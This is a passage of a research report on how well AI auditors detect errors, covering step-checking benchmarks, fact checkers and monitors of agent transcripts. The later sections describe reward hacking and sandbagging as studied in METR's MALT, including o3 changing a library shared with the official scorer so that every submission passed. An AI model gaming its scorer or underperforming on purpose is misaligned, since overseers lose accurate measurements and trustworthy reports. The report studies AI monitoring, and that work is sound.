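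The guarantee doesn't limit the number of strong checks, so a system with a useless weak check can meet its targets by sending nearly every answer to the strong check. It also covers only the average over all questions, so the error rate on a difficult subset may be much higher.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the worker and DeepSeek-Chat as the cheap check. DeepSeek-Chat is probably the more capable of the two, so the results say little about weak auditors. The strong check had access to the correct answers, which an expert reviewer would not. In one test, the worker filled in small 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time:

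| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With both targets at 1%, the policy kept nearly all the accuracy with 46% fewer strong checks. The saving was smaller on the hardest MATH problems. There, the policy reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while giving every answer a strong check reached 63.5% with 2.8. Right answers to those problems scored 0.64 on average and wrong ones 0.26. On the easiest problems tested, the averages were 0.90 and 0.33, so the policy could settle more answers without a strong check.

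### A second check on the flagged outputs

A check can be strong without having the answers. A second auditor can also review the flags, so that the repairer acts only when both auditors object. Anthropic uses a two-stage check like this in Claude Code's auto mode.

If the two auditors err independently, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-alarm rates. Two auditors that each have a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% have a combined recall of 64% and a combined false-alarm rate of 1%. For the worker with a 5% error rate, that leaves 32 correct flags and about 10 false alarms per 1,000 outputs, and precision rises from 30% to 77%. The repairer fixes about 19 errors instead of 24, but the audit helps even if every false alarm leads to a harmful repair. The second auditor also takes little compute, since it reads only the 135 outputs that the first one flagged. For the worker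 with a 1% error rate, the break-even *h* rises from 5% to 39%.

But two auditors may share errors, just as repeated readings by one auditor can. A correct answer with an unusual method may well look suspicious to both. If the second auditor confirms 60% of the first one's false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate falls only from 10% to 6%. A second check can also fail to help. When Hegde added one that could veto the replacement of a flagged answer, the system got 374 answers right instead of 375.

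Giving the second auditor the outputs that the first one passed has the opposite effect, because either auditor can raise a flag. With the same two independent auditors, recall rises to 96% and the false-alarm rate to 19%. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* reports a test of this arrangement on formation energies, a property of chemical compounds. The second check raised recall from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. For one model, Claude Sonnet 5, the second check also flagged 94% of the correct values and could not supply the right values to replace the wrong ones.

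### When a person checks the flags

A person who investigates a flag can dismiss it, so false alarms should cause fewer harmful repairs than they do with a model that tries to fix every flag it receives. But each flag takes time to investigate. If an engineer needs ten minutes per flag, the 135 flags in the first example take over 22 hours, or about 34 minutes for each real error. With the worker that errs 1% of the time, the engineer needs more than two hours per real error.

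Trębacz and colleagues published a rule for deciding which comments OpenAI's code reviewer should make. The value of a comment is

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

C_saved is the loss that a correct comment prevents, C_human verification is the effort of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further harm that a wrong comment does. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five minutes through distraction. A comment with a 30% chance of being correct then saves an average of 18 − 10 − 3.5 = 4.5 minutes, and comments are worth checking if that chance is above 23%. If a correct comment saves only half an hour, the chance has to be above 43%. A comment about a typing mistake in someone's private notes may be correct and still not be worth reading.

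False alarms also reduce people's trust in a reviewer, which is harder to measure than lost minutes. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a reviewer that is slow or raises too many false alarms, so they accepted somewhat lower recall to avoid this. For the automated checks used to train code-writing models, they instead put catching as many mistakes as possible ahead of avoiding false alarms, because nobody has to read each flag.

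When a model does the repairs, checking a flag takes only computing time, but a harmful repair may go unnoticed. Zhang accounts for both by weighting harmful repairs by λ and subtracting a penalty for computation. If damaging a right answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one unrepaired, λ is 2, and the break-even *h* in the first example falls from about 25% to 13%, before any penalty for computation.

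## Tests on mathematics and code with known errors

Researchers can measure an auditor's recall and false-alarm rate only on work whose errors they already know. To get such work, they have experts mark the first wrong step in solutions that models wrote, or they plant an error in a correct solution or program. Auditors of different strengths then judge the same items without being told about the errors. On the coat problem, an auditor would get credit for detection if it rejected the solution, and for localisation only if it named step 3.

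### From ProcessBench to Hard2Verify

ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) is one such test for mathematics. It contains various models' solutions to problems from school to olympiad level, most of which have a single final answer. The auditor must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions it passes. A harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so an auditor that approves everything scores zero.

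The workers in ProcessBench were weak or middling models. *Hard2Verify* uses stronger ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which have no short answer to look up. Fifty-two annotators, two-thirds of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, marked all 1,860 steps. They spent an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and their marks then went through three rounds of review. The annotators counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, so in the coat solution they would have marked steps 4 and 5 wrong as well as step 3.

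Scores fell sharply on the new material. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 58 on ProcessBench and 2.5 on the same task in Hard2Verify. The table shows the results for five auditors that judged every step. Its last two columns give discrimination (*d′*) and threshold (*c*), calculated from the published rates using the formulas in the previous section.

| Auditor | Wrong steps flagged | Right steps flagged | *d′* | *c* |
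|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57% | 7% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 7% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14% | 2% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Weak auditors in this test fail mostly by approving nearly everything. Their ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and the paper suggests that an auditor may need some of that ability to check work at all. In the last two columns, however, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4.1 are about equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones, but Qwen3-8B flags almost three times as many wrong steps because its threshold for flagging is lower. More suspicious instructions might help GPT-4.1 catch some of the errors it passes, but they would not make it as good as GPT-5 at telling right steps from wrong ones.

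Model size does not predict these results well. Qwen3-8B has about a ninth of Llama-3.3-70B's parameters but catches nearly four times as many wrong steps. When scored on whole solutions, gpt-oss-20B does as well as OpenAI's proprietary model o3. The two small models reason at length before they answer, while GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B do not. More reasoning also helped within a single model. The balanced score of gpt-oss-20B (the harmonic mean of the shares of wrong steps flagged and right steps passed) rose from 60 at its lowest effort setting to 71 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort readings barely helped. According to the paper, this is because checking a proof means working through its steps in order, which many low-effort readings cannot replace. The same result would also occur if the readings shared most of their mistakes.

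The paper also gives examples of errors that a fairly good auditor misses. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, approved both steps. Neither step contains an obviously false statement, so an auditor has to notice that something is missing.

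Hard2Verify finds that models mark more of their own steps correctly than they write correctly. An objection raised earlier is that a model that approved every step would do equally well at both. Across all three workers, an auditor that approved everything would agree with the annotators on 58% of steps. Llama-3.3-70B does only slightly better, at about 61%, but GPT-5 agrees on about 88%. The objection therefore largely holds for the weakest auditors, but the strongest model can tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

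These figures pool three workers, which probably makes the weak auditors look better than they are. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, so it supplied a large share of the errors. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each audited all three workers, and each caught Claude's errors most easily.

### How difficulty, worker and auditor affect detection

*Variation in Verification* examines these influences one at a time. It used 15 models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both worker and auditor. Each model answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, attempting every question 64 times. Each model also judged eight of every worker's answers to each question, half of them right and half wrong where possible. An answer counted as right if its final result matched the key. The paper measured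 a question's difficulty by the share of attempts that got it right, averaged across all the models.

The auditors raised false alarms on a smaller share of right answers when the questions were easier, but their recall showed no consistent trend with difficulty. This seems to be because auditors often solve the question themselves and compare results, which is how Chen and colleagues model a judge without an answer key. An auditor whose own solution is wrong then rejects a right answer. Another model read GPT-4o's explanations for its false alarms on hard questions and judged that 39% contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own working.

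An auditor that flags every answer different from its own can do worse than chance. Suppose a question has three options and the auditor always picks a wrong one. It then flags every right answer, but only half of the wrong answers if they are split evenly between the two wrong options. Some auditors did fall below chance on the hardest verbal reasoning questions, many of which have three options. Accidental agreement is much less likely for a proof or a program, which has no short list of possible answers.

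The worker's strength mainly affected recall. On the same mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak workers contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or stop before giving an answer, while strong workers are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong result. A model that classified 98,782 wrong answers found fewer surface faults as the workers got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B may also share errors because they belong to the same family, but recall fell similarly for nearly every auditor.

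This is the study's most discouraging result for using a small model to audit a larger one, because recall measured on a weak worker's errors will overstate the share of a strong worker's errors that the same auditor catches.

A stronger auditor helped on average, but how much it helped depended on the questions:

- On questions of middling difficulty, checking accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the auditor's own ability to solve them.
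- On hard questions it levelled off. In mathematics, accuracy averaged over right and wrong answers stopped at about 65%, and elsewhere it hardly rose at all.
- On the easiest questions, auditors that could all solve the problem still differed. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their checking accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points.

The last result matters for the claim that an auditor must be able to do the work. A model that can solve a problem may still miss a subtle fault in someone else's solution.

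The study then compares GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters. Each auditor discards the answers it rejects, and the gain is the rise in the share of right answers among those that remain. GPT-4o's advantage shrinks on very easy questions, on very hard ones and with strong workers. This doesn't show that the small auditor is good enough in those cases, because neither auditor adds more than about 10 percentage points, and often less. Very easy questions leave few errors to remove, and with strong workers both auditors miss most of the errors. On verbal reasoning by the strongest worker, both caught fewer than half of the errors, and the small auditor caught slightly more than GPT-4o.

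Pairing a weak worker with a strong auditor worked better. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

### Locating the error with the answer in hand

If auditors make mistakes because they cannot solve the problem, giving them the solution should help. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this with two collections of wrong solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step. One has 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems, and the test portion of the other has 2,077 solutions to harder problems. Six models had to identify the marked step, first with only the problem and the wrong solution, then with a correct reference solution as well.

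| | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, no reference | 54% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, with reference | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, with corrected version | 65% | 49% |
| Llama3-70B, no reference | 43% | 20% |
| Llama3-70B, with reference | 50% | 24% |
| Llama3-70B, with corrected version | 61% | 33% |

The reference solution helped five of the six models, but GPT-4o still missed the marked step in more than a third of the easier solutions and over half of the harder ones. One difficulty is that the reference may use a different method. In an example about kitchens on a space station, the reference takes three steps, while the wrong solution takes six and introduces an unknown *x*, so the two have little in common until near the end. An auditor that compares them step by step will find differences throughout.

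The last row for each model shows a remedy. The model first uses the reference to correct the wrong solution, keeping the original method and changing only what is necessary. It then compares the wrong solution with the corrected one. For the coat problem, the corrected solution would have the same five steps, with £16 instead of £20 at step 3, so the mismatch would be obvious. On the grade-school problems, this helped the weaker Llama model much more than it helped GPT-4o.

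Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve mathematics problems, became less accurate at locating errors when given more help. Its accuracy on the grade-school collection fell from 45% to 30% with the reference solution and to 19% with its own corrected version. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the first error in place and made up later steps to reach the right final answer, even though it could solve the same problems correctly by itself. Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's attempt at it.

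The type of error also mattered. When the worker had misunderstood the question, the auditors tended to name a step well after the mistake. The coat solution contains an error of this kind, and an auditor might well name step 4, where the wrong discount first changes the price.

Some of the misses may come from the marked error locations, because people can disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave o3 a right and a wrong solution to graduate-level science questions, told it which was which, and asked for the first error in the wrong one. It agreed with the experts 79% of the time. The best model that saw only the wrong solution agreed 69% of the time, so part of the remaining disagreement probably reflects ambiguous errors.

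### Small auditors trained for the job

Most of the auditors described so far were general-purpose models following instructions. Another approach is to train a model specifically to check work. A process reward model, for example, learns to score each step of a solution, and the user flags steps that score below a cut-off.

These specialist models did badly on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B flagged 28% of the wrong steps and 13% of the right ones. A 72-billion-parameter version had scored highest on ProcessBench, but it caught only 22% of the wrong steps. Both had been trained on easier mathematics, where a step usually counts as good if it can still lead to the known final answer, but a proof has no such answer.

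The 7-billion-parameter specialist also shows how false alarms accumulate. Its false-alarm rate is 13% per step, but a solution in this test has about nine steps, and a single flag rejects the whole solution. If the false alarms were independent, the auditor would reject about 71% of the right solutions. It actually rejected 56% of them, and 82% of the wrong ones. Judged only by recall on whole solutions, it would seem better than gpt-oss-20B, which rejected 77% of wrong solutions but only 10% of right ones.

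The best-known early specialist for code is OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written code and described them, and CriticGPT learned from those examples. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. CriticGPT was roughly as capable as the model whose code it read, so its success is stronger evidence that training improves auditors than that weak models can audit stronger ones.

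*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained auditors with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The auditor reads two to five programs that one worker wrote for the same task and must pick the only one that passes every test, without running any. In the full training method, the auditor reasons at length before answering, practises on fresh attempts of its own, and learns from both its wrong and its right attempts. Leaving out one of these three ingredients at a time shows how much each contributes. The table gives the share of correct choices, averaged over four test sets, where random guessing gets 32%.

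| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44% | 81% |
| Short reasoning only | 35% | 54% |
| No fresh attempts | 21% | 74% |
| No learning from wrong attempts | 32% | about 68% |

The small auditor depends most on fresh practice. Without it, the model produced a readable verdict in only 43% of cases, so it scored below random guessing. Long reasoning matters most for the large auditor, which does fairly well without fresh practice. According to Venkatkrishna and colleagues, skipping fresh practice saves about four-fifths of the training cost. The short-reasoning auditors started from a different base model, so that comparison may not fully isolate the effect of reasoning. A recipe tuned on a large auditor may still fail on a small one.

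Training did not make small auditors as good as larger ones. With the full method, the 14-billion-parameter auditor beat the smallest by 36 points. Letting auditors answer several times and taking the most common answer helped only modestly.

The auditors trained only on programs by fairly weak workers. On a test set of programs by stronger workers from the same model families, their accuracy fell by only about 5 points on average. The decline in *Variation in Verification* was much steeper, possibly because the tasks differ. An auditor that compares programs only has to pick the best from a set that includes a correct one, while an auditor given a single answer has to decide whether it is good enough. The wrong programs in the test set were also easy to reject, because they failed more than half of their tests. When the wrong programs came from weak workers but passed 70–90% of their tests,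 the largest auditor's accuracy dropped from 88% to 67%. A strong worker's wrong program will often be a near miss of this kind, so the drop may be larger in real use.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

If an auditor rejects an incorrect solution but misidentifies the error, the mistake may do no harm when the auditor is only screening answers. But whoever relies on its explanation to repair the solution will work on the wrong thing.

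Hard2Verify's published rates make it possible to count such cases, because the same step-by-step judgements determine both the auditor's verdict on a solution and the first step it marks as wrong. The rates correspond to 158 wrong solutions.

| Auditor | Wrong solutions rejected | First wrong step also correct | Share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 122 | 67 | 55% |
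| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 27 | 30% |

Weaker auditors catch fewer errors and mislocate more of the ones they catch. About seven in ten of Qwen3-8B's correct rejections point to the wrong place. Some of these may still be useful to a repairer, since an auditor that notices an error one step late has found a real problem. How the auditor is asked for the location can also change the result. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro located errors better when they judged every step than when they named the first wrong step directly, but the reverse was true for several weaker models.

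*FindTheFlaws*, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, covers medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Each auditor gives a verdict and describes any error it finds, and another model decides whether the description matches the expert's. On the science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 gave about equally accurate verdicts, but GPT-4o was clearly worse at describing the errors, a difference that scoring verdicts alone would have missed.

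In the programming part, the auditors judge other audits. GPT-4 had written arguments for and against 648 programs, half of them with planted bugs. Human programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. The prompts for some of these arguments included the verdict, so the share does not measure how often GPT-4 reasons badly on its own. The arguments are still a hard test for auditors. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, or the right one by faulty reasoning, the best model identified the fault in 77% of cases. When only the reasoning was faulty, the best model identified the fault in 40% of cases and a human expert in 26%. Experts also disagreed with one another about these cases, so some of the faults may be matters of opinion.

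Workers can also reach right answers through wrong reasoning, which affects any test that labels solutions by their final answer. Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives the example of a model that works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writing 12. The answer is right, although the multiplier should be 0.15 and 80 times 0.2 is 16. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge, and a panel of stronger models graded their steps. The panel judged the reasoning to be flawed for 50% to 69% of the right answers, depending on the model. These figures depend on the panel's standards and on a cut-off that Advani chose. *Variation in Verification* would count an auditor's rejection of such a solution as a false alarm, so some of the false alarms it measured may be justified criticism.

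Advani also trained an auditor with about 300,000 parameters to detect flawed reasoning. It takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to check a solution, using a numerical summary of the text and features such as length and number of steps. It flagged 87% of the solutions that the panel considered flawed, and 88% of its flags were correct. Because it was trained and tested with the same panel and the same three workers, it may have learned habits of style that go with low grades, and it could do much worse on another worker.

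### Recall and false alarms side by side

The table collects the main results. "Strong trio" stands for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.

| Task | Auditor | Worker | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad solutions (*Hard2Verify*) | GPT-5 | Strong trio | 94% | 14% |
| Same | gpt-oss-20B | Strong trio | 77% | 10% |
| Same | Qwen3-8B | Strong trio | 58% | 2% |
| Same | Llama-3.3-70B | Strong trio | 16% | 2% |
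| Same | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Strong trio | 82% | 56% |
| Mathematics answers (*Variation in Verification*) | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | Not given as a number |
| Same | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-32B | 17% | Not given as a number |
| Naming the first wrong step, harder problems (Srivatsa and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Mixed solutions | 39% located | No right solutions in the test |
| Choosing the right program (*Aletheia*) | Trained, 14 billion parameters | Open models, 7 to 70 billion | 81% chosen correctly | Does not apply |
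| Flawed reasoning (Advani) | Trained, 300,000 parameters | Three models, 7 to 8 billion | 87% | 12% of flags wrong |

The false-alarm rates for the four general-purpose models on Hard2Verify are based on only 42 correct solutions, so Qwen3-8B's 2% is one false alarm and gpt-oss-20B's 10% is four. The published rates for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B are consistent with a smaller set of about 100 solutions, 18 of them correct, so its 56% is ten false alarms and its row is not strictly comparable with the others.

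None of these tests gives the precision an operator would see, because errors are much more common in them than in a good worker's output. In Hard2Verify, 79% of the solutions are wrong, and about 97% of gpt-oss-20B's flags on whole solutions are correct. The model catches errors and raises false alarms at rates close to those of the example auditor in the previous section, so its precision would also be about 30% on a worker that errs 5% of the time. Recall may well be lower on such a worker, because its few remaining errors are probably the least obvious ones.

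Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the mistakes models make unprompted. An altered line in a textbook solution may stand out, which would make it easier to find. But selection can make planted errors harder to find. In each of the buggy programs in *FindTheFlaws*, GPT-4 planted a bug and then failed to notice it on review, so the set is hard by design, and perhaps hardest for auditors that resemble GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues warn that errors from a deceptive worker might also look different, although for the science questions, experts did try to write wrong solutions that would fool a non-specialist.

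People can mark only the errors they can find and agree on, so an auditor that notices a real mistake the annotators missed is scored as raising a false alarm. Recchia and colleagues excluded 97 of the 319 medical questions from their scores because neither of the two clinicians who answered each one had chosen the official answer. This was sensible, since nobody could say which solutions were wrong, but it removed the cases in which experts most need help. No test that relies on human marks can measure how well auditors do on errors that experts cannot identify.

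## Tests on documents and records of agents' actions

Auditing a summary mostly requires comparing two texts, which a small model may do nearly as well as a large one, whereas auditing a proof usually requires some mathematics.

### Checking a claim against a supplied text

In the simplest version of this task, the auditor receives a document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. Suppose the shop that sold the coat has this policy: "We refund any item that a customer returns within 28 days. We exchange reduced items but do not refund them." A customer-service model tells the buyer, "You can return your reduced coat within 28 days for a refund." The first sentence of the policy seems to support the claim and the second rules it out, so the auditor has to read them together. It needs no other knowledge of the shop, but it cannot tell whether the policy is out of date.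 If it is, the auditor may pass a false claim or flag a true one.

MiniCheck, published by Tang, Laban and Durrett in 2024, provided early evidence for small checkers. Its main model has 770 million parameters and was trained on examples that GPT-4 wrote. Some examples pair a document that supports a claim only when two of its sentences are combined with a version that omits one of those sentences. A checker that only matched words might accept the claim for both versions. On a collection of human-labelled claims, many of them written by much larger models, MiniCheck was about as accurate as GPT-4 at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost.

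However, both models scored only about 75% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of supported claims that the checker passes. Guessing scores 50%. A checker with 75% recall and a 25% false-alarm rate would score 75%, but most of its flags would be false alarms if the worker made few unsupported claims.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a later comparison by Seo, Han and colleagues, was less favourable to small checkers. The researchers tested twelve general-purpose models and one specialist checker on examples from 14 fact-checking collections. Frontier models, the most capable available, were among the best when their prompts included a few worked examples. Earlier comparisons had often left these out, so MiniCheck's tie with GPT-4 may be partly due to how researchers prompted GPT-4. Small checkers had more trouble with claims that require complex reasoning,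 although training on artificial multi-step examples helped. About 16% of the test examples were ambiguous or mislabelled, enough to change the ranking of the models, so a gap of a point or two between checkers is weak evidence that one is better.

Long documents cause a further problem for checkers that can read only a limited amount at once. A common solution is to split the document into pieces and accept a claim if any piece supports it. If the two sentences of the returns policy fall into different pieces, the piece with the first sentence supports the refund and the auditor passes the claim.

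### When the rule or the intention is missing

The returns policy states the rule the auditor has to apply, but someone checking grammar often has only the sentence and must already know the language's rules. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested 53 models on this knowledge in 30 languages, from English to Fijian and Dzongkha. Linguists wrote sentences that depend on features English lacks, such as vowel harmony in Finnish, which requires the vowels in a suffix to match those in the word. They checked one another's work and kept the hardest sentences. The models then judged whether each sentence was grammatical.

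Most models did little better than chance. The best reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If half of the sentences were ungrammatical, an auditor could get that score by catching 50% of them and wrongly flagging 16% of the grammatical ones. The models' mistakes were mostly missed errors, as were those of the weakest auditors in *Hard2Verify*.

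Reasoning at length reliably improved the models' translations, but it had less effect on their grammar judgements and made some of them worse. It clearly helped gpt-oss-20B check mathematics. One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can work out a missing line of algebra but not a rule of Finnish it never learned.

These scores are weak evidence of how well models judge ordinary grammar mistakes, because the linguists deliberately kept sentences that current models get wrong. Burkert and colleagues also found that models that score well on translation can be near chance at judging grammar. This does not establish that doing the task is easier than checking it, because they scored translations by having the model translate an English sentence into the other language and back, then comparing the two English texts. A wrong Finnish suffix could disappear in the translation back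 to English, so a good score does not show that the Finnish was grammatical.

An auditor may also lack a clear statement of what the user wanted. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three models write interactive interfaces for exploring business questions, such as what happens to fourth-quarter profit if marketing spending rises by 15% in the United States and falls by 10% in Europe. Depending on the model, between 17% and 45% of the attempts failed obviously, producing no working interface. Many of the others worked but answered a different question, omitting or misrepresenting the original question's objective in up to 77.5% of applicable cases and its constraints in up to 58.2%. Because these interfaces responded to the controls and looked plausible, finding the fault meant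 reading the code line by line.

Gathani and colleagues then had the models write a short specification with named properties such as scope, objective and constraints. A second stage turned the specification into an interface. An auditor can compare the specification with the question and see, for example, that the scope mentions only the United States and omits Europe. Targeted repair, guided by a list of error types, raised the share of correct specifications from about 52% to 80%, a net repair of about 59% of the faulty ones.

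The researchers judged the specifications against human-written statements of what each question meant, so these figures do not measure how well a weak auditor would perform. Specifications may still make a weak auditor's job easier, because comparing a few short fields with a question takes less skill than inferring a program's purpose from its code. But the auditor still has to understand the question. If a manager asks about "our best customers", the specification records what the worker took that to mean, and an auditor that makes the same guess will find nothing wrong, even if the manager meant something else.

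### Records of what agents did

A transcript of an agent's work contains what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their results, and may be far longer than a proof or a summary. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts, to test how well models can audit them. The agents used 21 different models and worked on software and research problems.

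The auditors looked mainly for reward hacking and sandbagging. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by changing the scoring program. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse than one can. An agent that fails honestly is doing neither, so an auditor sometimes has to judge why an agent failed as well as whether it did.

MALT contains 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking, more than a third of them by OpenAI's o3. METR found no natural examples of the most serious kinds of sandbagging, so it produced some by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, make excuses for refusing them or imitate a weaker model. These instructions often appeared in the agent's reasoning, which would have made the auditor's job too easy. METR therefore had another model edit the reasoning, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Human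 reviewers also confirmed 1,014 transcripts as harmless.

METR split each transcript into pieces for the auditors and attached the opening messages to every piece to show the task. The prompt listed examples of what to flag and what not to flag. Each auditor gave every piece a score from 0 to 10 and a reason for the score.

GPT-5 was the best auditor overall, ahead of GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family. METR ran both without extended reasoning. It gave every auditor the same prompt and suspects this is why the Claude models did rather poorly, so the ranking may partly reflect how well the prompt suited each model.

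A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with both GPT-5 models and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows each study's best auditors, with the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless transcripts.

| | Reward hacking caught | Sandbagging caught |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 87% | 78% |
| Hall and Thompson, 2026 | Nearly all | About 80% |

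OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the rerun, gives GPT-5's own recall for reward hacking as 98% and recall for sandbagging as 71–81%. If the 98% figure is right, better models cannot fully explain the improvement on reward hacking, because METR had also tested GPT-5. Different reasoning settings could explain part of it. The number of cases is also small enough that a few transcripts noticeably change the results.

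Of the five auditors, only GPT-5 nano is clearly weaker than workers such as o3, and GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than any agent in MALT. GPT-5 nano did recognise one elaborate case of cheating. The agent, o3, had to build a system that solved a programming-contest problem in Rust. It noticed that its own code and the official scorer shared a library, and changed a function there so that every submission would pass. o3 explained the plan plainly in its notes, and all five auditors agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking.

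Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the two studies would be comparable. A stronger model can't audit records it refuses to label, and safety training could make refusals more likely when the records describe sabotage or hacking.

### False alarms in a large collection

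METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because its staff could review roughly that share of runs during an evaluation. At that rate, a company whose agents complete 100,000 harmless runs a day would get 5,000 false alarms daily. Automated audits are already needed, as when METR had to rely on AI analysts to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in 2026.

OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With a 5% false-alarm rate and nearly perfect recall, that would mean about 3% of runs involved misconduct. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but this is difficult with many of METR's auditors because they rarely gave scores between 0 and 10. If almost every flagged transcript has a score of 10, a slightly higher threshold would still flag almost all of them.

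Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suited to catching nearly every case of misconduct, but are very useful for estimating how common it is. The arithmetic partly supports this. Let *q* be the share of runs that the auditor flags and *m* the share that involve misconduct. With recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*,

*q* = *mR* + (1 − *m*)*F*, so *m* = (*q* − *F*)/(*R* − *F*).

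Suppose the auditor flags 6.7% of runs, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then *m* is (6.7 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 2%. This estimate can be right even though most of the flags are wrong and nobody has investigated any of them.

But the method requires an accurate value for *F*. With a sample of 1,014 harmless transcripts, as in MALT, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% could be off by about 1.3 percentage points either way. If the true rate is 3.7%, the same flags imply that about 3.5% of runs involve misconduct, and if it is 6.3%, they imply about 0.5%. The auditor's error rates may also differ between test transcripts and a company's own. The method is more trustworthy when misconduct is common, or when people have checked many harmless runs from the same source. It is also more reliable for comparing two periods than for estimating the rate in one, if the error rates stay the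 same, because an error in *F* shifts both estimates in the same direction.

### Cheap specialist judges

GPT-5 nano is a general-purpose model following a prompt. In 2026, a researcher posted on an online forum about two small, informal experiments with a cheaper, specialised model. This model has 2 billion parameters and was trained to give text a single score for signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what a model's developers or users want. The results of both experiments are preliminary.

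The researcher trained one version of a 12-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples of insecure code and another on 5,000 examples of secure code. Earlier work had found that training on insecure code can make a model's answers worse on unrelated subjects. The scorer was trained on other examples from the same collection, then rated both versions' answers to everyday questions, such as whether to tell an insurer about a minor car accident.

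The scorer gave slightly higher ratings to answers from the version trained on insecure code, and the difference was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, could not distinguish the two versions, and neither could the 2-billion-parameter model without the special training. When the two versions wrote code, the scorer picked out the worse one about 66% of the time and Sonnet about 64%.

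The scorer may have learned to recognise traces of one training set, which would be much less useful than recognising misalignment. An earlier scorer responded to any extra training, harmful or not, and the researcher noticed only after adding a harmless version for comparison. The later scorer missed a type of security hole that was absent from its training examples, while Sonnet flagged it.

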